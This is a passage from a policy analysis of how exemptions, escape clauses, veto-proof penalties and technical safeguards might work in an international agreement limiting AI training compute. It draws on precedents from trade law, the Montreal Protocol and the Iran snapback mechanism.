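Ukraine's experience would make a defence ministry even less willing to disarm. Ukraine cut its stockpile of anti-personnel mines from 6.4 million in 2006 to 3.4 million in 2020, and in 2022 Russia, which had not joined the treaty banning these mines, launched a full-scale invasion.

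The rule could still be useful as an early warning. If no chips have been moved or disabled two months after a state gives notice, the other parties will know that it plans to keep them and will have ten months left to respond. But a government that reads the clause beforehand might avoid giving notice at all. It could hide chips first, rely on a security exception or announce a suspension, as Ukraine did when the treaty ruled out regular withdrawal. A clause requiring only that limits and inspections continue for the full twelve months would be easier to obey. The other parties would then face a rival with all its chips intact, but they would have had a year to prepare.

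## How one party's exemption changes the others' compliance

A party that withdraws from an agreement at least leaves the others free to rethink their own commitments. If it stays and claims an exemption, the others have to decide whether to keep obeying a limit that no longer fully binds it. Their decision can matter more than the exempt training run, because an agreement might survive one large run but not a dozen governments exceeding the limit.

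### Two opposed effects

Suppose the United States exempts a defence data centre from inspection. Chinese planners can see the building and estimate its power supply, but they cannot tell whether it is being used to train a code-breaking tool or a general-purpose model far above the limit. Cautious planners will assume the latter, which gives China a reason to exempt a site of its own. American planners will then make the same assumption about that site. Both governments could end up training without limits while still complying with the agreement.

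The fear is reasonable, because a country that holds back alone loses ground quickly. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

An exemption can weaken other parties' compliance before anyone uses it. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, points out that states that would prefer to cooperate invest less in compliance if they fear that others will later use a treaty's flexibility to avoid their obligations. Under a compute agreement, a government with that fear might keep a military project on standby instead of cancelling it.

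Imitation is harder to document. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) describes how trade exemptions spread from national law into treaties. Canada set up the first regime against dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices) in 1904. GATT later adopted a similar rule, and governments invoked it more than 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970. But these governments may have copied Canada because their own industries were demanding the same protection, not because Canada had gained an advantage over them. The countries that left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 all feared Russia, so they too may have been acting on a shared motive rather than imitating one another. And nobody has shown that the American waiver under the Chemical Weapons Convention led other states to write their own. A compute agreement would give governments a stronger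 reason to imitate than they had in any of these cases, because an exempt run could threaten them directly.

An exemption can also keep an agreement from collapsing. Helfer compares flexibility clauses to insurance: a government that cannot foresee its future needs will sign more readily, and accept deeper obligations, if it knows it can get relief. Finke expects flexibility to matter especially for AI, because governments will probably revise their views of its risks and benefits faster than in other fields. He argues that a party is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty.

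Escape clauses may also make negotiations easier. Rosendorff and Milner draw on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the longer a deal is likely to last, the more each side gains by holding out for favourable terms at the start. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so its negotiators would face this problem in full. If either side can get temporary relief later, the opening terms are less final, and each side has less reason to hold out for better ones.

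### What an escape should cost

Which effect is stronger depends largely on what a party must give up to use the exemption. Rosendorff and Milner analyse this with a model of two countries that trade repeatedly. The countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both do better if both keep trade barriers low than if both raise them, but each does best by raising its own while the other's stay low. The gain from cheating varies with political pressure at home, which neither government can predict.

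Without an escape clause, each country cooperates until it sees the other cheat, and then never cooperates again. This threat keeps both in line only if

largest gain from cheating < δ / (1 − δ) × loss per period after a collapse

where δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. If a shock is severe enough, the gain exceeds the right-hand side and the agreement collapses for good.

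An escape clause gives a government a third choice besides complying and cheating. It may break the rule for one period, make a payment, and then return to complying. The other country tolerates this because it may want the same relief one day. In the model, the payment does not have to go to the injured country, as long as that country can see it. An international body only has to confirm that the escaping government has paid. If that government has not paid, the other country treats the escape as cheating.

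The clause works if the loss from using it is large enough to deter routine use but smaller than the loss from breaking the agreement. In an invented example where complying counts as zero, cheating gains a party 2 in normal times and 6 in a crisis. If cooperation collapses, the party loses 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.7, those losses are worth 0.7 / 0.3 × 2, or about 4.7, today.

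| Cost of escape | Normal period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies, since breaking the agreement would lose 2.7 | Breaks the agreement, for a net gain of 1.3 |
| 1 | Escapes, for a net gain of 1 | Escapes, for a net gain of 5 |
| 3 | Complies, since escaping would lose 1 | Escapes, for a net gain of 3 |
| 5 | Complies | Breaks the agreement, because escaping would gain only 1 |

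Any cost between 2 and 4.7 has the same effect as 3. The party complies in normal times and stays in the agreement during a crisis. Below 2, it uses the escape clause all the time, so the limit does little to restrain it. Above 4.7, the clause has no effect.

The illustration simplifies by assuming two identical parties who detect every breach at once and never forgive one. It also assumes that a crisis is a temporary shock that gives the escaping party no lasting advantage, and that a collapse costs 2 per period. In Rosendorff and Milner's full model, the upper limit depends on how often each side expects to use the clause later, so it would not be exactly 4.7.

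Later work has changed the assumptions about political pressure. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider governments that alone know how much pressure they are under. Requiring a government to give something up in exchange for an escape helps, because it must do so even if it is exaggerating its crisis. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, however, argues that if lobbies create the pressure themselves, a traditional escape clause can no longer provide flexibility when a political shock comes. AI companies could create such pressure by warning, accurately or not, that a rival country is about to pull ahead.

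### Where compute breaks the model

The other parties may be unable to penalize a powerful state enough to keep it from using its exemption routinely. Suppose that by withholding chips they can impose a penalty of 3 on a mid-sized country, but only 1 on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The mid-sized country would use its exemption only in a crisis, whereas the United States would use its exemption in every period. The other parties would lose each time, and would soon have little reason to comply themselves.

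A powerful state can also negotiate treaty text that makes exemptions easier to use. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, argues that states with large markets are better able to get the rules their industries want, and tests this theory on 330 trade agreements. In 1998, Turkey concluded an agreement with Slovakia that restricted all the common escape clauses, and one with Hungary that restricted only two. Hungary's economy was more than twice as large as Slovakia's, but it also faced more competition from Turkish imports, so size may not be the whole explanation.

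A great power might also lose less than 4.7 by breaking the agreement. Finke notes that if the parties cannot halt each other's AI development, great powers have only minor material reasons to comply, and a violation would mainly damage their reputation. A good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, but Finke is unsure they will.

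A single exempt run could also bring a lasting lead. Suppose it yields an advantage worth 3 in every later period, on top of the immediate gain of 2. With a discount factor of 0.7, the future advantage is worth 7 today, so the run gains 9 even in a normal period. The escape cost would have to exceed 9 to deter it, but the party would rather break the agreement than pay more than 4.7. No escape cost can then both deter the run in a normal period and keep the party from breaking the agreement. An advantage of just 1.2 per period is enough to cause this.

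How long a lead lasts depends partly on the other parties. The American lead is now a few months because Chinese companies keep training larger models. Countries that complied with a compute agreement could not train the models they needed to catch up, so their restraint would help the exempt party stay ahead. They would have good reason to respond at once instead of waiting to see whether the lead would last.

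The model also assumes that everyone sees a breach, but a violator can choose to cheat where detection is less likely. Suppose inspectors would detect 90 per cent of forbidden runs at ordinary sites, while intelligence agencies alone would detect 30 per cent at exempt ones. If exempt sites hold 5 per cent of all chips, the average detection rate across all chips is still 87 per cent. But the violator will use an exempt site, so the chance of detection is only 30 per cent.

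| Where the party cheats | Chance of detection | Expected cost of a collapse | Net gain in a normal period | Net gain in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | 90% | 4.2 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Exempt site | 30% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

At an ordinary site, cheating is not worthwhile in normal times, and in a crisis the party does better by escaping openly, which carries a penalty of 3 and gains it 3. At an exempt site, secret cheating is worthwhile in normal times and better than an open escape in a crisis. A security exception with a well-chosen penalty is therefore of little use if the agreement also keeps inspectors out of defence facilities, because a government would have no reason to announce an escape and accept the penalty when it could train the same model unobserved.

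### Evidence from trade and other treaties

Trade history supports the idea that governments use an exemption less when using it is more burdensome. GATT's safeguard clause, which allows temporary protection when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry, entitled exporting countries to compensation or retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, far less often than the antidumping rule. In the United States, the average number of safeguard complaints never rose above 11 a year, while complaints about dumping and foreign subsidies reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the difference to the greater burden of using the safeguard clause.

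Compensation and retaliation may not have been the main deterrent, however. According to research that Helfer cites, they came to play only a trivial role in the safeguard system. The standard of proof was also higher for safeguards than for any other exemption in GATT, which could explain much of the difference.

When one trade exemption was hard to use, governments turned to easier options, such as imposing antidumping duties or pressing exporting countries to limit their own sales. In a compute agreement, the easiest exemption would likewise determine how hard it is to avoid the limits. There is little point in making a security exception hard to use if a ministry can carry out the same training run simply by reclassifying a commercial data centre as a defence site.

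Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether exemptions lead states to commit to more. They compared states with and without a domestic antidumping system, which a government needs in order to use the WTO's main flexibility provision. Their statistical model accounts for the fact that states joining the WTO are also more likely to set up such a system, which would skew a simple comparison. They found that states with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

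This is good evidence that an exemption can attract states to an agreement and get them to concede more. It is less clear that protection fell overall. Kucik discusses critics who say that flexibility only moves protection from tariffs to less visible barriers. The equivalent for compute would be a government that cuts its declared training while moving the work to exempt sites. Industry-level data from developing countries also show no sign that antidumping measures increased liberalisation, and some sign that they held it back.

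Most trade agreements have an escape clause, but most treaties do not. In Barbara Koremenos's random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, 19 per cent have an escape clause and 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause. Governments seem more inclined to keep a right to leave than a right to temporary relief. Helfer reports that more than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's earlier sample of 142 treaties had no exit clause, although most treaties in that sample were bilateral. These figures do not measure whether the drafters' choices improve compliance.

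Arms control treaties rarely allow temporary relief. Rosendorff and Milner cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, because interest groups are less organised and the military often helps to negotiate the terms. By that reasoning, compute is closer to trade, since AI companies and their investors would press governments for relief. But drafters may also have avoided temporary relief because a state that builds a weapon during six months of relief still has it afterwards, just as a state that trains a model would still have the model.

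Evidence from human rights treaties suggests that domestic courts and voters restrain a government's use of exemptions more than international review does. Several of these treaties let a state suspend certain rights in an emergency if it notifies the other parties. Helfer describes a study covering 1976 to 2007, which found that the states most likely to do this were stable democracies where courts and voters could hold the government to account. These states generally disclosed which rights they were suspending and for how long. Another study found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. However, courts and voters can't do much about an AI training run they don't know about.

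Retaliation is another reason the results from trade may not carry over to AI. If a country raises a tariff, its partners can raise one of similar value, and all of them can lower their tariffs later. Responding in kind to an exempt training run would mean carrying out another training run, which might restore the balance between two rivals but would add to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Tariffs are also public, since importers have to pay them, so injured countries know about them immediately.

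### Sanctions and force against a great power

If the other parties cannot safely respond to a training run by starting their own, they need a different penalty. Article XII of the MIRI draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, force, even if a veto stops the Executive Council from acting.

Scher and colleagues justify this as a deterrent. A government that expects others to disable a forbidden project has little reason to start one, and if the threat is believable, nobody has to carry it out. Force could also address the problem of a lasting lead by removing the gain instead of adding a later penalty. In the illustration, a run with a lasting advantage was worth 9. If the other parties had an 80 per cent chance of destroying the project before it finished, the run would be worth only 1.8 on average, and an escape cost of 3 would deter it again.

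The threat is more believable if governments share the drafters' view of the stakes. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and a government that agreed with them might risk a war to stop a project. They also expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. The coalition could offer access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and impose sanctions on countries that refused to join.

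This is a plausible way to deal with a small country, but if the violator is the United States or China, the coalition has lost one of its two leaders. Sanctions would seriously harm the countries imposing them, and a military strike could lead to nuclear war. The violator might therefore doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, especially if it believed its own project was safe. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but the target could repair the damage and resume training. It might also mistake the attack for the start of a larger one.

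The right to strike could make a crisis more dangerous. Scher and colleagues list incentives for a first strike among the risks of advanced AI. If a treaty authorised strikes on data centres, each side would fear an attack whenever the other accused it of cheating. It would have good reason to disperse its chips, hide them or defend them with missiles, which would make verification harder. An attack would also be difficult to justify under the UN Charter, which permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and which prevails over conflicting treaties.

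Article XII is self-judging in much the same way as a security exception, because the party that attacks also decides whether the evidence is good enough. That party could be mistaken, or it could use a weak suspicion as a pretext for damaging a competitor's AI industry. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors later failed to find.

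Exempting a lawful military site from inspection makes a rival more likely to attack it by mistake, because the rival has worse evidence of what happens there. Suppose that one suspected site in ten is hosting a forbidden run, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm at 30 per cent of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Only 40 per cent of their alarms would be right. If inspectors could enter, and they detected 90 per cent of forbidden runs and wrongly accused 1 per cent of innocent sites, about 91 per cent of their accusations would be right.

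If an agreement contained both Article XII and a security exception, one government could decide that its essential interests required a large training run, and another could decide that the run justified an attack. Each would claim that the agreement allowed what it did. The drafters would have to state which right prevails, and any answer would be hard to negotiate. If the exception prevailed, a party could invoke it to protect a dangerous project, but if the right to use force prevailed, the exception would offer little security to a government that relied on it.

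## Legal safeguards on invoking an exemption

Drafters could avoid some of these conflicts by settling in advance how a party may invoke an exemption. Trade, environmental and arms control treaties have rules for this, and the MIRI draft includes versions of two of these rules.

| Safeguard | Route it restrains | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Scope exclusions and security exceptions | Proposed in the MIRI draft |
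| Expiry dates and compensation | Security exceptions and excluded sites | Inferred from trade law |
| Reversed voting | Vetoes | Inferred from UN sanctions on Iran |
| Ban on reservations | Exclusions that a party adds when it joins | Inferred from several treaties |
| Review of national laws | National waivers | Inferred from the process for joining the WTO |
| Written reasons and fast review | Security exceptions and refusals of inspection | Proposed in the MIRI draft for attacks on AI projects; inferred for training runs |
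| Suspension by the other parties | Any route that ends in a serious breach | General treaty law, which applies unless the agreement says otherwise |

None of these rules stops a party from withdrawing altogether.

### Approval in advance

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the technical body grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, or create a presumption in favour of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A government that wants a large medical model could therefore apply for a single run, and the agreement would not need to exclude medicine from its scope, an exclusion that governments could stretch to cover other work.

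The article sets no maximum size for an exempt run and no expiry date. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so neither could exempt itself. But they could trade approvals, each accepting a large run by the other. The other parties would have no vote. The Director-General might resist, but the two powers appoint and can recall the Director-General.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a long record of authorised exemptions. Industrialised countries had to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2005. A country could still ask the other parties for a "critical use" exemption if it determined that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no feasible alternative. In the United States, growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency, the government submitted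 a request, a technical committee reviewed it, and the parties decided how much to allow, a process that took up to three years.

EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the amounts as percentages of the American baseline, which was about 25,500 tonnes a year.

| Year | United States requested | Parties authorised | Share of the request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 95% |
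| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 91% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 90% |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 95% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 86% |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 87% |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 88% |

The other parties cut every request, but never by more than about 14 per cent. The authorised amount fell by 94 per cent in eight years mainly because the United States kept asking for less. Having to justify each use may have pushed growers towards substitutes, but better substitutes would have reduced the requests anyway, and these figures do not show how much each contributed.

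The methyl bromide exemptions were narrow. The 2005 list in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Annex II* names sixteen American uses, from 2,865 tonnes for field tomatoes to 0.9 tonnes for smokehouse ham. By 2016 only two remained, California strawberries and dry-cured pork. UNEP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Use* lists no American report on alternatives after 2014.

The parties still permitted the United States 6,898 tonnes of methyl bromide production and consumption for 2006, more than the other twelve countries on the list combined, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions*. Yet at the end of 2005 the country still held 9,974 tonnes made before the phase-out, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The critical-use limits also did not cover quarantine and the treatment of goods before shipment, which had a separate exemption.

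The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA over these stocks, arguing that the agency had allowed more new production in 2005 than the parties' decisions permitted. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington held that those decisions were international political commitments, which American courts could not enforce. If a compute agreement worked the same way, a president could exceed an authorised limit without breaking American law. To prevent this, each party would have to pass legislation making the common body's decisions binding.

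Methyl bromide was also an easier case than AI. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, so an exemption for 2 per cent of the old amount causes only a small part of the old damage. But a single exempt training run could produce the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. The features worth copying are the named use and the fixed quantity. A government asking for an exempt run should also have to list the models it already has, to guard against the problem of the unused stocks.

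### Expiry dates and compensation

Trade law offers a model for a temporary, conditional exemption. The WTO Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, sets conditions for using GATT's safeguard clause to restrict imports. A government must first investigate and publish its reasons. The restriction may last up to four years, or up to eight with an extension, and if it lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. After it ends, the government generally must wait as long as the restriction lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again.

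The government must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If they reach no agreement within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw concessions of similar value. But they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the restriction otherwise follows the rules. Negotiators added this delay to make safeguards more attractive than the informal export limits governments had been using.

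These rules have restrained even the United States. In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, 21 months after imposing them.

In 2018, the United States imposed steel tariffs on grounds of national security. China and several other WTO members treated them as disguised safeguards and raised tariffs in return. But in 2023 a WTO panel held that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under the security exception, and that China's retaliation was therefore unlawful. Other panels had already found that the security exception did not justify the American tariffs. The United States had thus avoided the safeguard rules on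 expiry and compensation by invoking an exception that gave it no valid defence.

A compute agreement could prevent this by attaching the same conditions to every exempt run, whatever clause the party cites. The party could compensate for a run by switching off chips elsewhere. As in the escape-cost model, the compensation would have to be large enough to discourage routine use of exemptions but smaller than what the party would lose by breaking the agreement.

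An expiry date works best for an exempt site, because inspectors can return and the chips can go back into the count. It does less for an exempt training run, because the model remains after the exemption ends. A clause exempting a run would have to limit the total compute and specify who may keep and use the model.

### Reversed voting

Drafters can prevent a veto from blocking a penalty by making the penalty automatic and requiring a vote to stop it. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 did this in 2015 as part of the nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries. The deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran. If a participant notified the council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Diplomats call this mechanism "snapback".

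France, Germany and Britain triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief, which also received four votes in favour, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose them, but their vetoes were useless because the rule was reversed and the council had to vote to continue the relief. Britain, France and the United States did not need their own vetoes because both resolutions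 fell far short of the nine votes required.

The sanctions returned in law, but the system for administering them was not restored. Russia and China say that the three European countries could not invoke the mechanism because they had broken the deal themselves. The United States said in March 2026 that Russia and China were blocking the work of the sanctions committee, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The committee still had no chair in September. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions.

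On 17 September 2026, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. They could do so because Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions from a veto but not the monitoring of them. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and France says it will study how to enforce them. According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), one option is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States, similar to the arrangement for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024.

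The mechanism's expiry date also caused a dispute. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the sanctions returned. Iran argues that everything created under the resolution ended that day, and repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026 quoted in the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. A drafter should state explicitly that a penalty remains in force after the clause that triggered it expires.

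The sanctions have not restored inspections either. In late October 2026, the head of the IAEA was still asking for access to key Iranian sites, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Israel and the United States had bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and a new war began in February 2026, so one cannot blame the mechanism alone for the lack of access.

A compute agreement could use reversed voting for penalties against the United States or China. Restrictions on chip supplies would begin 30 days after an accusation unless the council voted to block them, and the accused could not veto them. But the accuser could veto the council's decision to block them, which would let each power penalise the other whenever it liked. Requiring the technical body to certify a fact first, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, would reduce this risk. The drafters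 would then also have to protect the technical body's staff, budget and appointments from vetoes, or a great power could leave it unable to certify anything.

Drafters would also have to define who can trigger the mechanism. In August 2020, the United States tried to trigger the snapback mechanism of the Iran nuclear deal, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and the attempt failed.

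### Reservations and national laws

A ban on reservations stops a state from joining a compute agreement while excluding, say, its defence laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its articles, as do the mine ban treaty and the statute of the International Criminal Court. Parties to these treaties at least start with the same written duties.

A government can try to get around a ban on reservations by calling its reservation a declaration or an "understanding". In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights considered an "interpretative declaration" that Switzerland had attached to the European Convention on Human Rights, which limited the right to a court hearing. The court treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full obligation. Switzerland accepted the ruling. A compute agreement could likewise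 provide that a party remains fully bound whatever statement it attaches. This would need a tribunal that the great powers accept, and the United States Senate has already objected to bans on reservations.

A reservation ban also doesn't stop a party from writing a waiver into its ordinary legislation. To catch such a waiver, the other parties would have to read each party's implementing law before the agreement takes effect for that party. Similarly, when a country applies to join the WTO, a working party of existing members examines its trade laws and negotiates changes before admission. China's accession took 15 years, and its government says the central authorities reviewed and revised more than 2,300 laws and regulations.

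The process worked because China wanted to join and the members could block it. The United States and China, however, would be founding members of a compute agreement, which would be worth little without them. Either could present a law with a national waiver and leave the other to accept it or abandon the agreement. The other would still have some leverage, because it could refuse to let its own obligations take effect until the waiver was removed.

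Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, with its inspection waiver, in October 1998, about eighteen months after the Convention had entered into force. If a party can legislate after an agreement enters into force, a review held before then would have no legislation to examine. The agreement should therefore take effect for a party only once its legislation is in place. It should also require the party to submit later amendments for review, because a new legislature could add a waiver. The other parties could not veto an act of Congress, but they could agree beforehand that a waiver suspends the party's access to imported chips until it repeals the waiver.

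### Written reasons and a decision within days

Article XII of the MIRI draft requires a party that attacks an AI project to publish a statement that explains the protective purpose of the action, identifies the activities and assets it targets, and sets out the conditions under which it will stop. The party may delay the statement for security reasons. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

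The same duties would suit a government that invokes a security exception or refuses an inspection. It would have to name the threat, the site and the amount of compute, and explain why a smaller run would not be enough. Anyone could later compare the model's use with the stated purpose. The draft's weakness is that the reviewer is a council whose two members could probably veto findings against themselves.

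An independent tribunal can decide quickly if its rules require it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a special procedure for ships that a coastal state has detained. In its first case, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied on 13 November 1997 for the release of the tanker *Saiga* from Guinea. The tribunal ordered the release 21 days later, on 4 December, but Guinea kept the ship until the end of February 1998.

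A detained ship is still there when the judges rule, but a training run could be finished by then. The party would therefore have to wait for the decision before starting, as with an authorised exemption. It could still refuse to take part in the proceedings, as China did in the South China Sea case. The tribunal ruled against China's claims in 2016, and China declared the award null and void. The ruling gave other governments a legal basis for their objections, but China stayed in the disputed waters.

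### When the others suspend their duties

If a party breaks the agreement despite these safeguards, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the others suspend their own obligations. The breach must be "material", meaning that the party either repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but the International Court of Justice has treated the rules on material breach as largely customary law, which also binds states outside the Convention.

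In a treaty between two countries, the injured party may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more members, the options are:

- all the other parties may agree unanimously to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone;
- a party that the breach especially affects may suspend it between itself and the violator;
- any other party may suspend its own obligations altogether, if a breach by one radically changes the position of all.

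The last option was written with treaties such as disarmament agreements in mind, and it would probably fit a compute agreement. A country can raise a tariff against one partner alone, but if it trains a dangerous model, the model might endanger everyone, including countries that kept their word.

Suppose each forbidden run carries an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster. If one party violates the agreement with a single run and nine others respond with one run each, the total risk rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. The response would make sense only if the violator's lead were itself a comparable danger, and governments might judge that differently.

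Suspension is also hard to reverse. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing a material breach by Russia. Russia denied the breach and announced its own suspension the same day. Neither returned to the treaty. The United States withdrew that August and, just over two weeks later, tested a type of missile the treaty had banned.

Article 60 does not allow parties to suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, even after another party's breach. It also lets treaties set their own rules on breach. A compute agreement could therefore keep the training limit and inspections in force after a breach, while allowing the other parties to stop sending the violator chips, chipmaking equipment and spare parts, and to withhold approval of the violator's monitored runs.

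A government would find this hard to accept if its main rival was training without limits. It could still withdraw, but the MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice. Drafters might shorten the notice period after a certified breach to give the government a lawful alternative to cheating, but one breach could then end the agreement within months.

Article 60 also gives a party no right to respond to another party's valid exemption, however dangerous, because a run that the exemption permits is not a breach. Agreeing on what counts as a breach is therefore as important as agreeing on how to respond to one.

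### A clause for an emergency training run

The illustrative clause below combines several of these safeguards. It assumes the thresholds in the MIRI draft, and no government or research group has proposed it in this form.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who may ask | Only a party's head of government, in writing to all parties. The request names the threat, the site and the existing models that proved inadequate |
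| Compute ceiling | One run of up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, on no more than 4,000 H100-equivalents. The ceiling falls each year as algorithms improve |
| Monitoring | Inspectors from three other parties stay at the site, receive copies of the model during training and can order the power off |
| Review | Five experts, chosen by lot from a list agreed in advance, decide by majority within ten days. American and Chinese nationals do not sit on the panel, and no party has a veto. Silence means refusal |
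| Expiry | Permission ends after 60 days. The party may use the model only for the stated purpose, under monitoring, for one year. It may not ask again for two years |
| Compensation | The party switches off 8,000 other H100-equivalents for a year |
| Refusal | The run stays illegal. Starting it or expelling inspectors is a material breach. All other parties must then stop supplying chips, equipment and parts until two thirds of them vote to resume |

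The ceiling is roughly the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, so it allows no training run larger than one a developer had completed by 2025. It has to fall over time because the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued for three years, a run at the original ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that now takes about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

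A government that needs a model quickly might prefer to adapt an existing one. The MIRI draft forbids further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement, so the clause would need a separate, lower ceiling for such training. Otherwise a party could use the whole 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that was already near the frontier.

Four thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need 36 days to reach the ceiling. A ten-day wait is therefore short compared with the run, and a month of training would be too slow to counter an attack that unfolds in hours. The limit on chips also gives inspectors time to stop a run that shows worrying results.

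Suppose the United States asks for a run, the panel refuses, and the president orders it anyway. He would have no reason to respect the limit on chips. With 100,000 H100s, the run would reach the ceiling in 35 hours and could continue well beyond it, so the clause would not prevent the United States from building the model.

If the United States expelled the inspectors, its request would already have identified the site and the purpose. The agreement defines expelling them as a breach, so no council vote would be needed to establish one. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to stop delivering the chips, memory and lithography machines on which American companies depend. Each government would already have the power to do so if the parties had reviewed one another's implementing laws.

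It is doubtful that they would use it. All three rely on the United States for their security, and Washington would call the panel's decision invalid, as Russia and China did with the sanctions on Iran. The compensation would not deter the United States either. At the 2025 price, 8,000 H100s are worth about $250 million, which is little to a great power that expects a decisive lead. China would also be hard to deter, because American export controls already deny it many advanced chips, so the other parties would have less left to withhold.

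A mid-sized country that imports all its chips would have much more to lose. It could finish one illegal run with the hardware it had, but it could not expand or replace that hardware afterwards, and most suppliers could join the embargo without American or Chinese permission. If the country later offered to comply again, the other parties could require it to delete the model before they resumed deliveries, but they could not confirm that no copy remained.

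## Technical safeguards that survive an exemption

An embargo on new chips leaves a government with the chips it already has. Technical safeguards would give other parties partial control over those chips. A government that invoked a security exception or withdrew from the agreement would be legally free to train a model, but could not do so without those parties' cooperation.

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues name three safeguards that could survive an exemption, though the MIRI draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install shutdown devices in each other's clusters, new chips could be designed to stop working unless several parties kept approving them, or important data centres could move to third countries.

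An agreement with controls that let one party disable another's chips would have to specify whether a party may use them to block a training run under a lawful exemption. If the exemption entitles a government to the run, a rival that disables the chips may be in breach. Drafters could prevent this by stating that no exemption entitles a party to the other parties' approval.

### Shutdown devices and foreign data centres

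In the version that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters. This penalty is severe and crude, because the chips may serve hospitals and banks as well as an army. A government that suspected a single illegal run would have to choose between permanently shutting off the whole cluster and doing nothing. But neither country would gain by striking first, because the other could shut off clusters in return without needing its own AI chips.

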